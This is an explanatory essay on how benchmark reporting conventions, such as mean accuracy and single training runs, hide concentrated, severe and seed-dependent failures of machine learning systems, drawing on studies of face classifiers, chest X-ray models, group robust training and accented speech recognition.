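# How benchmark reporting conventions hide the worst failures of machine learning systems

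## How a benchmark score is made and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare machine learning systems (programs that learn a task from data). A case, also called an "instance" or "item", is a single task on which a system gets a score, such as labelling a photograph, answering an exam question or repairing a software bug. Most published results are aggregate scores, which summarise the results on many cases in one number, usually a mean. A system with 95% accuracy, for example, got 95 of every 100 cases right.

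An accuracy score shows how often a system failed on the test, but not where or how badly. The system's failure distribution describes how often it fails, on which cases, in which runs and how badly. Two systems can have the same accuracy but very different failure distributions.

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each fail 500 of 10,000 test cases, so both are 95% accurate. A's failures are spread evenly across the test, and each causes 1 unit of harm, measured in whatever way suits the application. Of B's failures, 300 fall in a single group of 500 cases, such as the patients of one hospital or the users who write in one language. Ten of B's failures cause 1,000 units of harm each, and the other 490 cause 1 unit each.

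| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 cases | 500 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Failures in the group of 500 | 25 | 300 |
| Accuracy in the group | 95% | 40% |
| Accuracy on the other 9,500 cases | 95% | 97.9% |
| Total cost of failures | 500 | 10,490 |

A leaderboard would list A and B as tied. But if the task is a yes-or-no question, B would be less accurate than a coin toss for people in the affected group, and an insurer would pay out about 21 times as much for B's mistakes as for A's.

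### From one outcome to a headline

Chance affects a benchmark score even before the test begins. A training run carries out a training procedure once and produces one model. The model's starting values and the order of its training data are typically random, and a number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same procedure with another seed gives a somewhat different model. Chance also affects each attempt, meaning one try at one task, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says in its guide for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), that outputs vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove this randomness. One cause is the way providers process requests in batches.

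Each attempt leaves a record. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, the record can include every command the agent issued. The AI developer Anthropic calls this record a transcript and the scoring logic a grader. In the simplest case, the grader reduces the whole transcript to a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, so the score doesn't show how the attempt failed. Some zeros are undeserved. Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written although it had found the user a better solution. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that bugs sometimes get in an agent's way during a test, so a pass rate alone could understate its abilities. Other zeros greatly understate how bad the failure was. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers sent to the US standards agency NIST, contrasts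 two agents that would both score 0, one that returns its results in the wrong format and one that deletes a company's live database.

Next comes the mean. If $s_i$ is 1 when the system gets case $i$ right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then over $n$ cases

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}.$$

The sum is the same whichever cases score zero. If all 500 zeros moved to a different 500 cases, the accuracy would still be 95%, so A and B get the same score.

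The mean depends on the mix of cases, which the benchmark's builders chose. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, give the example of a face classifier that does worst on darker-skinned women. The same classifier scores much higher if it is tested only on light-skinned faces. Similarly, if the group of 500 is dropped from the test, B scores 97.9%, well ahead of A. If the group is doubled in size and its failure rate stays the same, B scores 92.4%, well behind A.

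A results table condenses this information further. Typically each method has a row and each benchmark a column, and a cell may hold the result of one training run or a mean over several. Some benchmarks also average across tasks. Burnell and colleagues point out that the overall leaderboard score for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives a sports-understanding task the same weight as a causal-reasoning task. Outsiders could undo much of this averaging if they had the results for each case, but researchers rarely release them. Burnell and colleagues blame this partly on incentives, since tidying and publishing the data takes work and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems.

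The public gets even less information. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how comparisons of leading models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight selected benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes chief executives reciting their company's MMLU score to shareholders, a single number that summarizes performance on 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

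### Four ways to hide a failure

Averaging can hide failures that are concentrated in one group, as it does with B's 300 failures. The obvious remedy is to also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among a stated set of groups, which is 40% for B.

A failure can also appear in only some runs or attempts. Suppose a laboratory trains five models from five seeds, and four of them reach 97% while one reaches 87%. The mean is again 95%, and a reader who sees only the mean has no warning that a sixth model might turn out badly. Repeated attempts by one trained model raise a similar problem. The Princeton University researchers compare an agent that always fails on the same tasks with an equally accurate agent that fails on different tasks each time. A company can send the tasks the first agent fails to a human, but it has no way of knowing which of the second agent's tasks to send.

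Accuracy counts every error equally, so it doesn't reflect how severe the errors are. B's ten expensive failures are 2% of its failures but account for 95% of their cost, and they lower its accuracy no more than ten trivial failures would. Measures such as CVaR (conditional value at risk), the mean loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, are designed to account for severity.

Finally, a failure can be too rare for the test set. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 representative cases has a 99% chance of containing no such failure. Fuller reporting cannot help here, because nobody has observed the failure. B's weak group and its serious errors, by contrast, are already in the test results, provided that someone has labelled the groups and rated the severity of the errors.

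A single failure can combine several of these, and the worst ones probably do. Almost no results table now in use would show a serious error that affects one small group in one attempt out of thousands.

### Why the mean became the standard

There is a good case for the convention. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the field before 1987 as a set of competing theories of intelligence with no shared standard for settling disputes. Funders, above all the US defence research agency DARPA, then pushed researchers towards measurable progress on well-specified tasks. This led to the "common task framework", in which everyone works on the same dataset, the organisers hold back part of it for testing, and a computer does the scoring. Lotfi and colleagues criticise organising the field around benchmarks, but they grant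 that shared tasks and metrics made it possible to compare progress across laboratories and easier for funders to understand it.

Means are also easy to produce and statistically stable. A tester needs only a right answer for each case, without group labels or a price for each error. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy is at most one percentage point either way. For a system at 95% accuracy, it is about 0.4 points. Finer measures are less precise because they rest on fewer cases. In a group of 500, the interval at the same accuracy widens to about 2 points either way. B's total cost is even less stable, since a fresh test of the same size could easily turn up seven expensive failures, or thirteen, which would shift the total by thousands while hardly changing the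 accuracy. A tester may therefore prefer the mean simply because it is likely to change little on a new test.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces benchmarking to a simple recipe: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set and let their builders compete. Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that their scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, but defends the practice because the rankings often carry over to new data even when the scores do not.

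The evidence comes mostly from ImageNet, a photograph-labelling benchmark central to image recognition in the 2010s. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using photos from the same website and a similar period and giving labellers the same instructions. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, far more than chance could explain, but their ranking barely changed. One of the strongest models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, which had set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

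Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, assembled a dataset of ImageNet's size, 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, and made it as unlike ImageNet as they could in other respects. The categories were arbitrary, and the labels came from noisy web captions that no human had checked. They trained six well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best got about 50% right, against about 85% on ImageNet, but all six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The paper explains this with a thought experiment. If two benchmarks are identical except that a different share of the labels in each has been replaced with random ones, the accuracies will differ, perhaps by a lot, though both benchmarks measure the same thing.

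The argument is weaker for language models, as Hardt says in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically agreed on the order of about three pairs of models in four. The average rose to 0.76 when every model first received the same extra training for each benchmark. This is good evidence for the cramming explanation, but public rankings involve no such extra training.

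The order of closely matched models can change even when the overall ranking is stable. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, re-ranked language models using only the questions that showed little sign of favouring one family of models over another. The new rankings stayed close to the old (tau between 0.900 and 0.948), but near-tied models could swap places. They want evidence that any lead of less than one point survives a change in the mix of questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models ranked by how often they gave unsafe answers. The models at the extremes mostly kept their places, while those in the middle, where a buyer is most likely to need help, moved with the choice of benchmark and scorer.

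### Judging a method and judging a system for use

Even perfectly stable rankings would show only which system has the higher mean score. Someone who picked a top model from the original ImageNet list would have picked well, but would have expected about 17 mistakes per hundred photographs and got about 28 on the new ones.

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) argue that evaluators tend to confuse whether a model is better than some alternative with whether it is good enough. They call an evaluation "learner-centric" if it is meant to judge the learning method, and "application-centric" if it is meant to predict what will happen when a particular model is deployed among particular people. They compare this to judging a drinking glass, which depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss. After reading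 200 papers from leading conferences on language and vision, they concluded that research evaluations are mostly suited to judging learning methods. That is reasonable for research, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses the same results to decide whether to deploy a model.

To get from "this model is fit for use" to "this model is accurate", Hutchinson and colleagues argue, an evaluator has to make six assumptions. Three of them bear directly on A and B. One is that the input no longer matters once the model has made its prediction, which rules out any breakdown by group. In their example, a vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement and one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road have made the same mistake. Another is that all failures are equivalent, which turns B's ten disasters into ten ordinary errors. A third is that the test data resemble what the system will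 meet in use, and this is riskiest for unusual inputs. (The other three are that only consequences matter, that a model can be separated from its surroundings, and that its effects on different people fit on one numerical scale.)

These assumptions may do little harm when a researcher is comparing two training methods, but a hospital choosing between A and B needs to know about the group and the ten disasters before it needs a ranking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Hutchinson and colleagues add that even sophisticated evaluations tend to drop only one or two of the assumptions. For instance, some studies test how small changes in the input affect a model's predictions but still score the results by accuracy, which would count B's ten disasters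 as ten ordinary errors.

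## Averages over cases and the groups they conceal

An accuracy score is also a weighted mean of the accuracies in the groups that make up the test. If group $g$ holds a share $w_g$ of the cases and the system gets a fraction $a_g$ of them right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_m a_m.$$

System B's weak group holds 500 of the 10,000 cases, so B's overall accuracy is $0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.979 = 0.95$. B is 55 points less accurate than A in that group, but the group is only a twentieth of the total, so this lowers B's overall accuracy by 2.75 points. B makes up the difference by being 2.9 points more accurate than A on the other cases.

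The same sum gives a limit on how bad things can be. If overall accuracy is $A$, a group with share $w$ has an accuracy of at least

$$\frac{A-(1-w)}{w},$$

which is the value when every single error falls inside the group. At 95% overall, a group with half the cases must be at least 90% accurate, and a group with a tenth of them at least 50%. For a group with a twentieth of the cases the limit is zero, so the system could fail on all of them. Any group whose share is no larger than the overall error rate is in this position. Whether errors really pile up like that is a matter for experiment.

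### Errors that pile up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. None of the companies gave results on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation, and those benchmarks would have been little help. In IJB-A, for example, a US government dataset that its makers intended to be geographically diverse, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker".

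| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A breakdown by one attribute would have revealed only part of this, because each group's score is itself an average over smaller groups. Microsoft's program was wrong on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The overall score also depends on the mix of faces. With the same error rate for each group but IJB-A's proportions, the three programs would have scored roughly 98%, 97% and 95%, instead of the 93.7%, 90.0% and 87.9% they got on the new portraits.

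The African parliaments' photographs were, on the whole, lower in resolution and more varied in pose than the others. To check whether this explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. In that set, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Photo quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the paper leaves open whether the cause was skin colour itself or something that goes with it, such as face shapes that were rare in the training data. The programs date from spring 2017, so the figures don't describe what these companies sell now.

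Testers can think to check results by sex and skin type, but in medicine the group that matters may be one that nobody recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem "hidden stratification". A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing.

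The study's main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The researchers took an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain, and scored the two groups separately. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

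The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. These patients made up 80% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases in the test. The model was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed it because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that this problem is common, since serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones and so get less weight in any average.

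The same paper has a milder example. A model for spotting hip fractures had an almost perfect AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of those the radiologist classed as subtle.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

The ranking of models barely changed when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, so a reader might accept all this and still trust the ranking. Researchers call a similar pattern "accuracy on the line". They plot each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, the points often lie close to a rising line, so whatever improves a model on the first kind of data also seems to improve it on the second. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps on the training data but misleads elsewhere, like the chest drain,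 and many people have concluded from these plots that such correlations are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive correlation between models' accuracy on their original distribution and on new data is often a product of averaging. Their search method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the new data on which models with higher original accuracy do worse.

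The search starts with a large and varied population of models, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, all trained on the same home data. For each model the researchers record its accuracy on home data it has not seen. They also fill in a large table of zeros and ones, with a row for each model and a column for each of the $d$ new cases, to show which model got which case right. Then they fix a subset size $S$ and look for the $S$ columns on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their accuracy at home. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each case gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the computer adjusts the weights $s$ step by step to minimise

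$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{home}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\right) + \lambda\left(S-\textstyle\sum_j s_j\right)^2.$$

The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Finally, the researchers measure the correlation again on models they did not use in the search.

These are the largest subsets for which they list a correlation of −0.3, their threshold for calling the line reversed:

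| Dataset and task | New cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
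| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the new chest X-rays, as usually expected, but −0.60 on the 55,000 that made up 77% of them. Both can be true because the total is a weighted sum, and the better models' gains on the remaining 23% outweighed their losses on the 55,000.

To test whether the search just collects hard or mislabelled cases, Salaudeen and colleagues picked the cases that the most models got wrong, at each subset size, and computed the same correlation. It was near zero, as expected, since good and bad models alike fail on a case that is merely hard. For the correlation to turn negative, the better models must rely on something that the worse ones rely on less. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The result also held with a rank correlation, which a few odd models can't distort. It held, but was weaker, when the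 models used in the search and those used in the check had entirely different architectures.

This is convincing evidence that a positive correlation overall can hide a negative one within subsets of the data, but it is less clear how much this matters to a hospital. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warns that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.3 is only a loose tendency, so the best model on average may not be the worst on those data. A negative correlation also doesn't imply low accuracy, since every model still beat chance on the Camelyon subsets.

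The subsets are also hard to recognise. In the X-ray data, 68% of the selected cases were labelled with a pleural condition (one affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of all the new cases, so no doctor would consider them a distinct patient group. When the researchers tried general vision-language models without any training on the task, the correlations stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers don't treat this as a sign of robustness, because the models may have seen these public datasets before.

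In related work described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen advises favoring benchmarks on which accuracy on the line does not hold, because only those test a model's resistance to spurious correlations.

### Worst-group accuracy

In the notation used above, worst-group accuracy is $\min_g a_g$. The work that turned this from a fairness concern into a routine metric was about training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, asked whether one could train a model for its worst group directly. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the mean loss (a numerical penalty for errors) as small as possible over all the training examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

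$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \text{mean loss of } \theta \text{ on group } g.$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group, by more if the loss was high, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model with a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore gain influence until the model improves on them. This added less than 5% to the computing time.

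Sagawa and colleagues tried this on three datasets in which some feature often accompanies a label without determining it. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are much more common in the contradictions.

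At first group DRO barely helped on two of the three. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, and then the loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the algorithm has nothing left to push on. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either method. What made the difference was to stop the networks from fitting the data so closely, with a strong penalty on large parameters or by ending training early. After a search over such settings, the test results were:

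| | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so a leaderboard sorted by average accuracy would have ranked the group DRO model second every time. These were small models that nobody would choose now, but the results show how the choice of metric affects the ranking.

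Simply giving small groups more weight in training worked nearly as well as group DRO on two of the datasets but worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. But group DRO requires someone to label the group of every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging that calls group DRO the canonical worst-group objective, lists several later methods that need fewer labels, for instance by concentrating on the examples that are hardest for the model.

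### Recent systems

The best recent evidence comes from speech recognition, perhaps because accents form natural groups. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred words spoken. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 well-known systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the systems' developers had not used in their own tests. For each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The gap, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 points (Irish against Southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English).

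Over time, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount on only two of the eight sets, and on one of those the latest releases widened it again, back to its four-year average. A single release could also sharply increase errors for one accent. For speakers whose first language is Nkore, Meta's MMS model made 65 more errors per hundred words than an earlier system on one set of short sentences, while its error rate on mainstream US English changed far less.

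Developers could easily have missed high error rates on accented speech. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in developers' technical reports took any account of accents. Even a varied test set doesn't reveal the problem if the developer publishes one mean for all of it. In VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours, or 1.6%. At that weight, a 30-point rise in the error rate on accented English would raise the overall rate by about half a point.

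Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded role-played customer calls in 14 English accents and tested 12 open models on them. The best model averaged 8.3% errors, but 4.7% for Australians and 11.1% for Scots. Their results also contain a neat case of progress by average. Between versions 2 and 3 of OpenAI's Whisper Large the mean error fell from 16.0% to 15.0%. Indian English accounts for more than the whole improvement: its error rate dropped from 33.0% to 11.9%, while the mean over the other 13 accents rose from 14.7% to 15.3%. On seven of the 14 accents, among them British, Mexican and South African, the newer version did worse. (Whisper's scores changed a lot with the way the testers cut up the recordings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

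In *CARB* (2026), a dataset of mostly short spoken answers, speech recognisers' error rates were roughly twice as high for people with heavy accents as for native speakers. Even the best recogniser made mistakes in about 40% of the accented answers that human tutors had judged acceptable.

Published comparisons for language models are more piecemeal. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models in Singaporean and African American English on questions they had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU. Any rewording would probably have caused some of that loss, since a few of the original correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

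In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), models gave a correct meaning for an average of 4.24% of words from the Mainz dialect, compared with 86.89% of English words. Model size made little difference, and the best model, Llama-3.3 70B, reached only 6.27%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions on everyday US culture and 12% of those on Ethiopian culture.

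*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

### Groups that nobody has named

Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups are compared. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) describes a model that checks photographs of the eye for retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The share of cases it missed differed by 3 percentage points between men and women, and by 43 between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. A developer who compared only men and women would have truthfully reported that the model missed nearly the same share of cases in each group.

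Listing every group is not feasible either, because five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Those five attributes would probably not have included whether the patient had a chest drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. An expert can list the relevant subtypes beforehand and label the test set accordingly, but this is slow and misses any subtype the expert doesn't foresee. Someone can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the drains were discovered, but a rare group may produce too few errors to notice. A program can also search for groups automatically.

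They tried a basic version of the third. A neural network represents each image as a long list of numbers, and a standard clustering method (k-means) can group images with similar lists. They then compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. This worked well for pneumothorax: 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would have a good chance of spotting the difference. The method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where degenerative joint disease, a known weak spot of that model, made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

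*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why clustering a network's internal representations may miss some failures. Training pushes a network to discard information that seems irrelevant to the task, such as small differences in how a scanner produced the image. If one of those differences causes errors, the representations may no longer contain it, and clustering them cannot recover it.

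OODSelect avoids this problem because it uses only the record of right and wrong answers. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried picking the new images farthest from the home data, as measured by a general image model, they did not find the subsets with reversed lines. But OODSelect needs hundreds or thousands of models, which a hospital with one model to check doesn't have, and it returns a list of cases without explanation. The researchers asked AI models to describe what the selected cases had in common. For VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, one answer was "x-ray or radiographic", and the researchers concede that this step does not yet work reliably.

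Automatic discovery is useful for finding groups on which a model may be failing, but a person then has to examine them. It works best when the model represents the failing group differently from other cases. Finding no such group is weak evidence that none exists.

### Why the lowest score comes out too low

An incomplete list of groups makes worst-group accuracy look too good. Chance has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 cases into 20 groups of 50, and the system is exactly 90% accurate on every group. Each group should contain five errors, but some will have three and some eight, and the tester reports the unluckiest. If $F(k)$ is the probability that a group has at most $k$ errors, the probability that all 20 groups have at most $k$ is $F(k)^{20}$, and the expected number of errors in the unluckiest group is

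$$\sum_{k=0}^{49}\left(1-F(k)^{20}\right) \approx 9.3.$$

The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 81.5%, even though the true accuracy is the same for every group. It would be 80% or lower in roughly four out of ten such tests.

The size of this bias depends on the number and size of the groups. With five groups of 50, the expected minimum is about 85%, so a developer can raise the reported figure by 3.5 points just by looking at fewer groups. This creates a bad incentive, and it means that worst-group figures from tests with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. Larger groups reduce the bias considerably, and with 20 groups of 500 the expected minimum is about 87.5%. B's weak group, at 40% on 500 cases, is far too low to be explained by chance, and the gains that Sagawa and colleagues reported are far too large.

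Intervals help too, if they account for the selection. For a group with 40 right answers out of 50, the usual 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which excludes the true accuracy of 90%. An interval adjusted for having looked at 20 groups runs from about 59% to 92%. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) follows good practice by giving an interval for every group's mean and testing every pair of groups for a difference. But 20 groups make 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% level nine or ten would look different by chance, so the tests need the same kind of adjustment.

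The cleanest solution is to choose the groups before seeing any results, or to pick the worst group on one half of the data and measure it on the other half. In the example with 20 equal groups, the group picked on the first half would score about 90% on the second. Metzger and colleagues instead chose the worst accent, from as many as 22, on the same recordings they used to measure the gap, so their gaps are probably somewhat too wide, though hardly by enough to explain 26 points.

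What counts as a case also needs care. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that a hundred recordings of one person are not a hundred independent cases. They recommend averaging over each speaker first and then over the speakers in the group. If error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation $\sigma$, then to detect a true gap of $\delta$ between two groups a tester needs

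$$n > \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

speakers in each, where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are constants set by the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed gaps. With typical choices, a spread of 15 points and a gap of 10, that is about 35 speakers. For a gap of 5 points it is four times as many. More recordings per speaker hardly help.

Beck and colleagues had 10 to 16 speakers per accent. All 12 of their models did worse on Singaporean English than on Australian English, but they were all tested on the same ten Singaporean speakers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

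Finer groups expose more failures, as *Gender Shades* shows for women, but they contain fewer people, so their figures are less reliable. Coarse groups can also mislead about causes. Herron and colleagues mention a dataset in which men had twice the error rate of women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American.

They advise merging very small groups into an "other" category, and sometimes leaving out a speaker whose speech the system recognizes much less accurately than the rest. Both steps make sense for estimating how well a system works for a typical member of a group, but they are a bad idea when looking for the worst failures, because the speaker left out is the one for whom the system performed worst.

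A group's mean can also hide its worst errors. *FuseAlign* (2026) tested programs that match each word of a transcript to its moment in a recording. Several had a lower mean error on non-American speech than on American speech but made more catastrophic errors on the non-American speech. The two sets of recordings also differed in other ways, so accent may not be the cause, but a tester who compared only the means would have looked for the worst failures in the wrong group.

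Most of this is easier to settle when building the test than when reporting the results. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises makers of test sets to define the relevant subsets from the start, by patient, medical condition and scanning equipment, and to keep the records that identify them. It adds that results on subsets are an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator. Model cards are also meant to include results by group, but developers can't report them for groups that the test set never recorded.

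## Reporting one training run, or the mean of several

Even a full breakdown by group describes only one trained model. If the developer repeated the training with another seed, the new model might be weak on a different group, or might not work at all. Readers can't estimate how likely that is from the results of one run, and often can't do much better with a mean over several.

### What the seed changes

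Besides a model's starting values and the order of its training data, the seed can fix which examples the training program draws from a larger pool, how it crops or distorts pictures, and which parts of the network it temporarily switches off at each step (dropout). The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. Each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so small early differences can grow, and two runs can end with very different parameters.

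Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of random variation changed the scores on five tasks, varying one at a time, with 200 training runs for each. Drawing a different sample of data changed the scores most. The model's starting weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance as the data sample, and about as much as the order of the examples. Researchers who vary only the starting weights, as many do, therefore see only part of the variation.

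The problem became obvious early in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings except for the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although both used the same algorithm. Some of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five will exaggerate the difference, but papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs.

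The problem also affects large language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The spread in accuracy across the three runs was larger than the effect of any change in data or method that the paper tested. The share of answers missing the final line that the prompt asked for ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread precisely. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

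Safety scores vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless general-purpose data, five times for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, one model might comply with 73% or with 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. (Randomness in the answers may explain some of this.)

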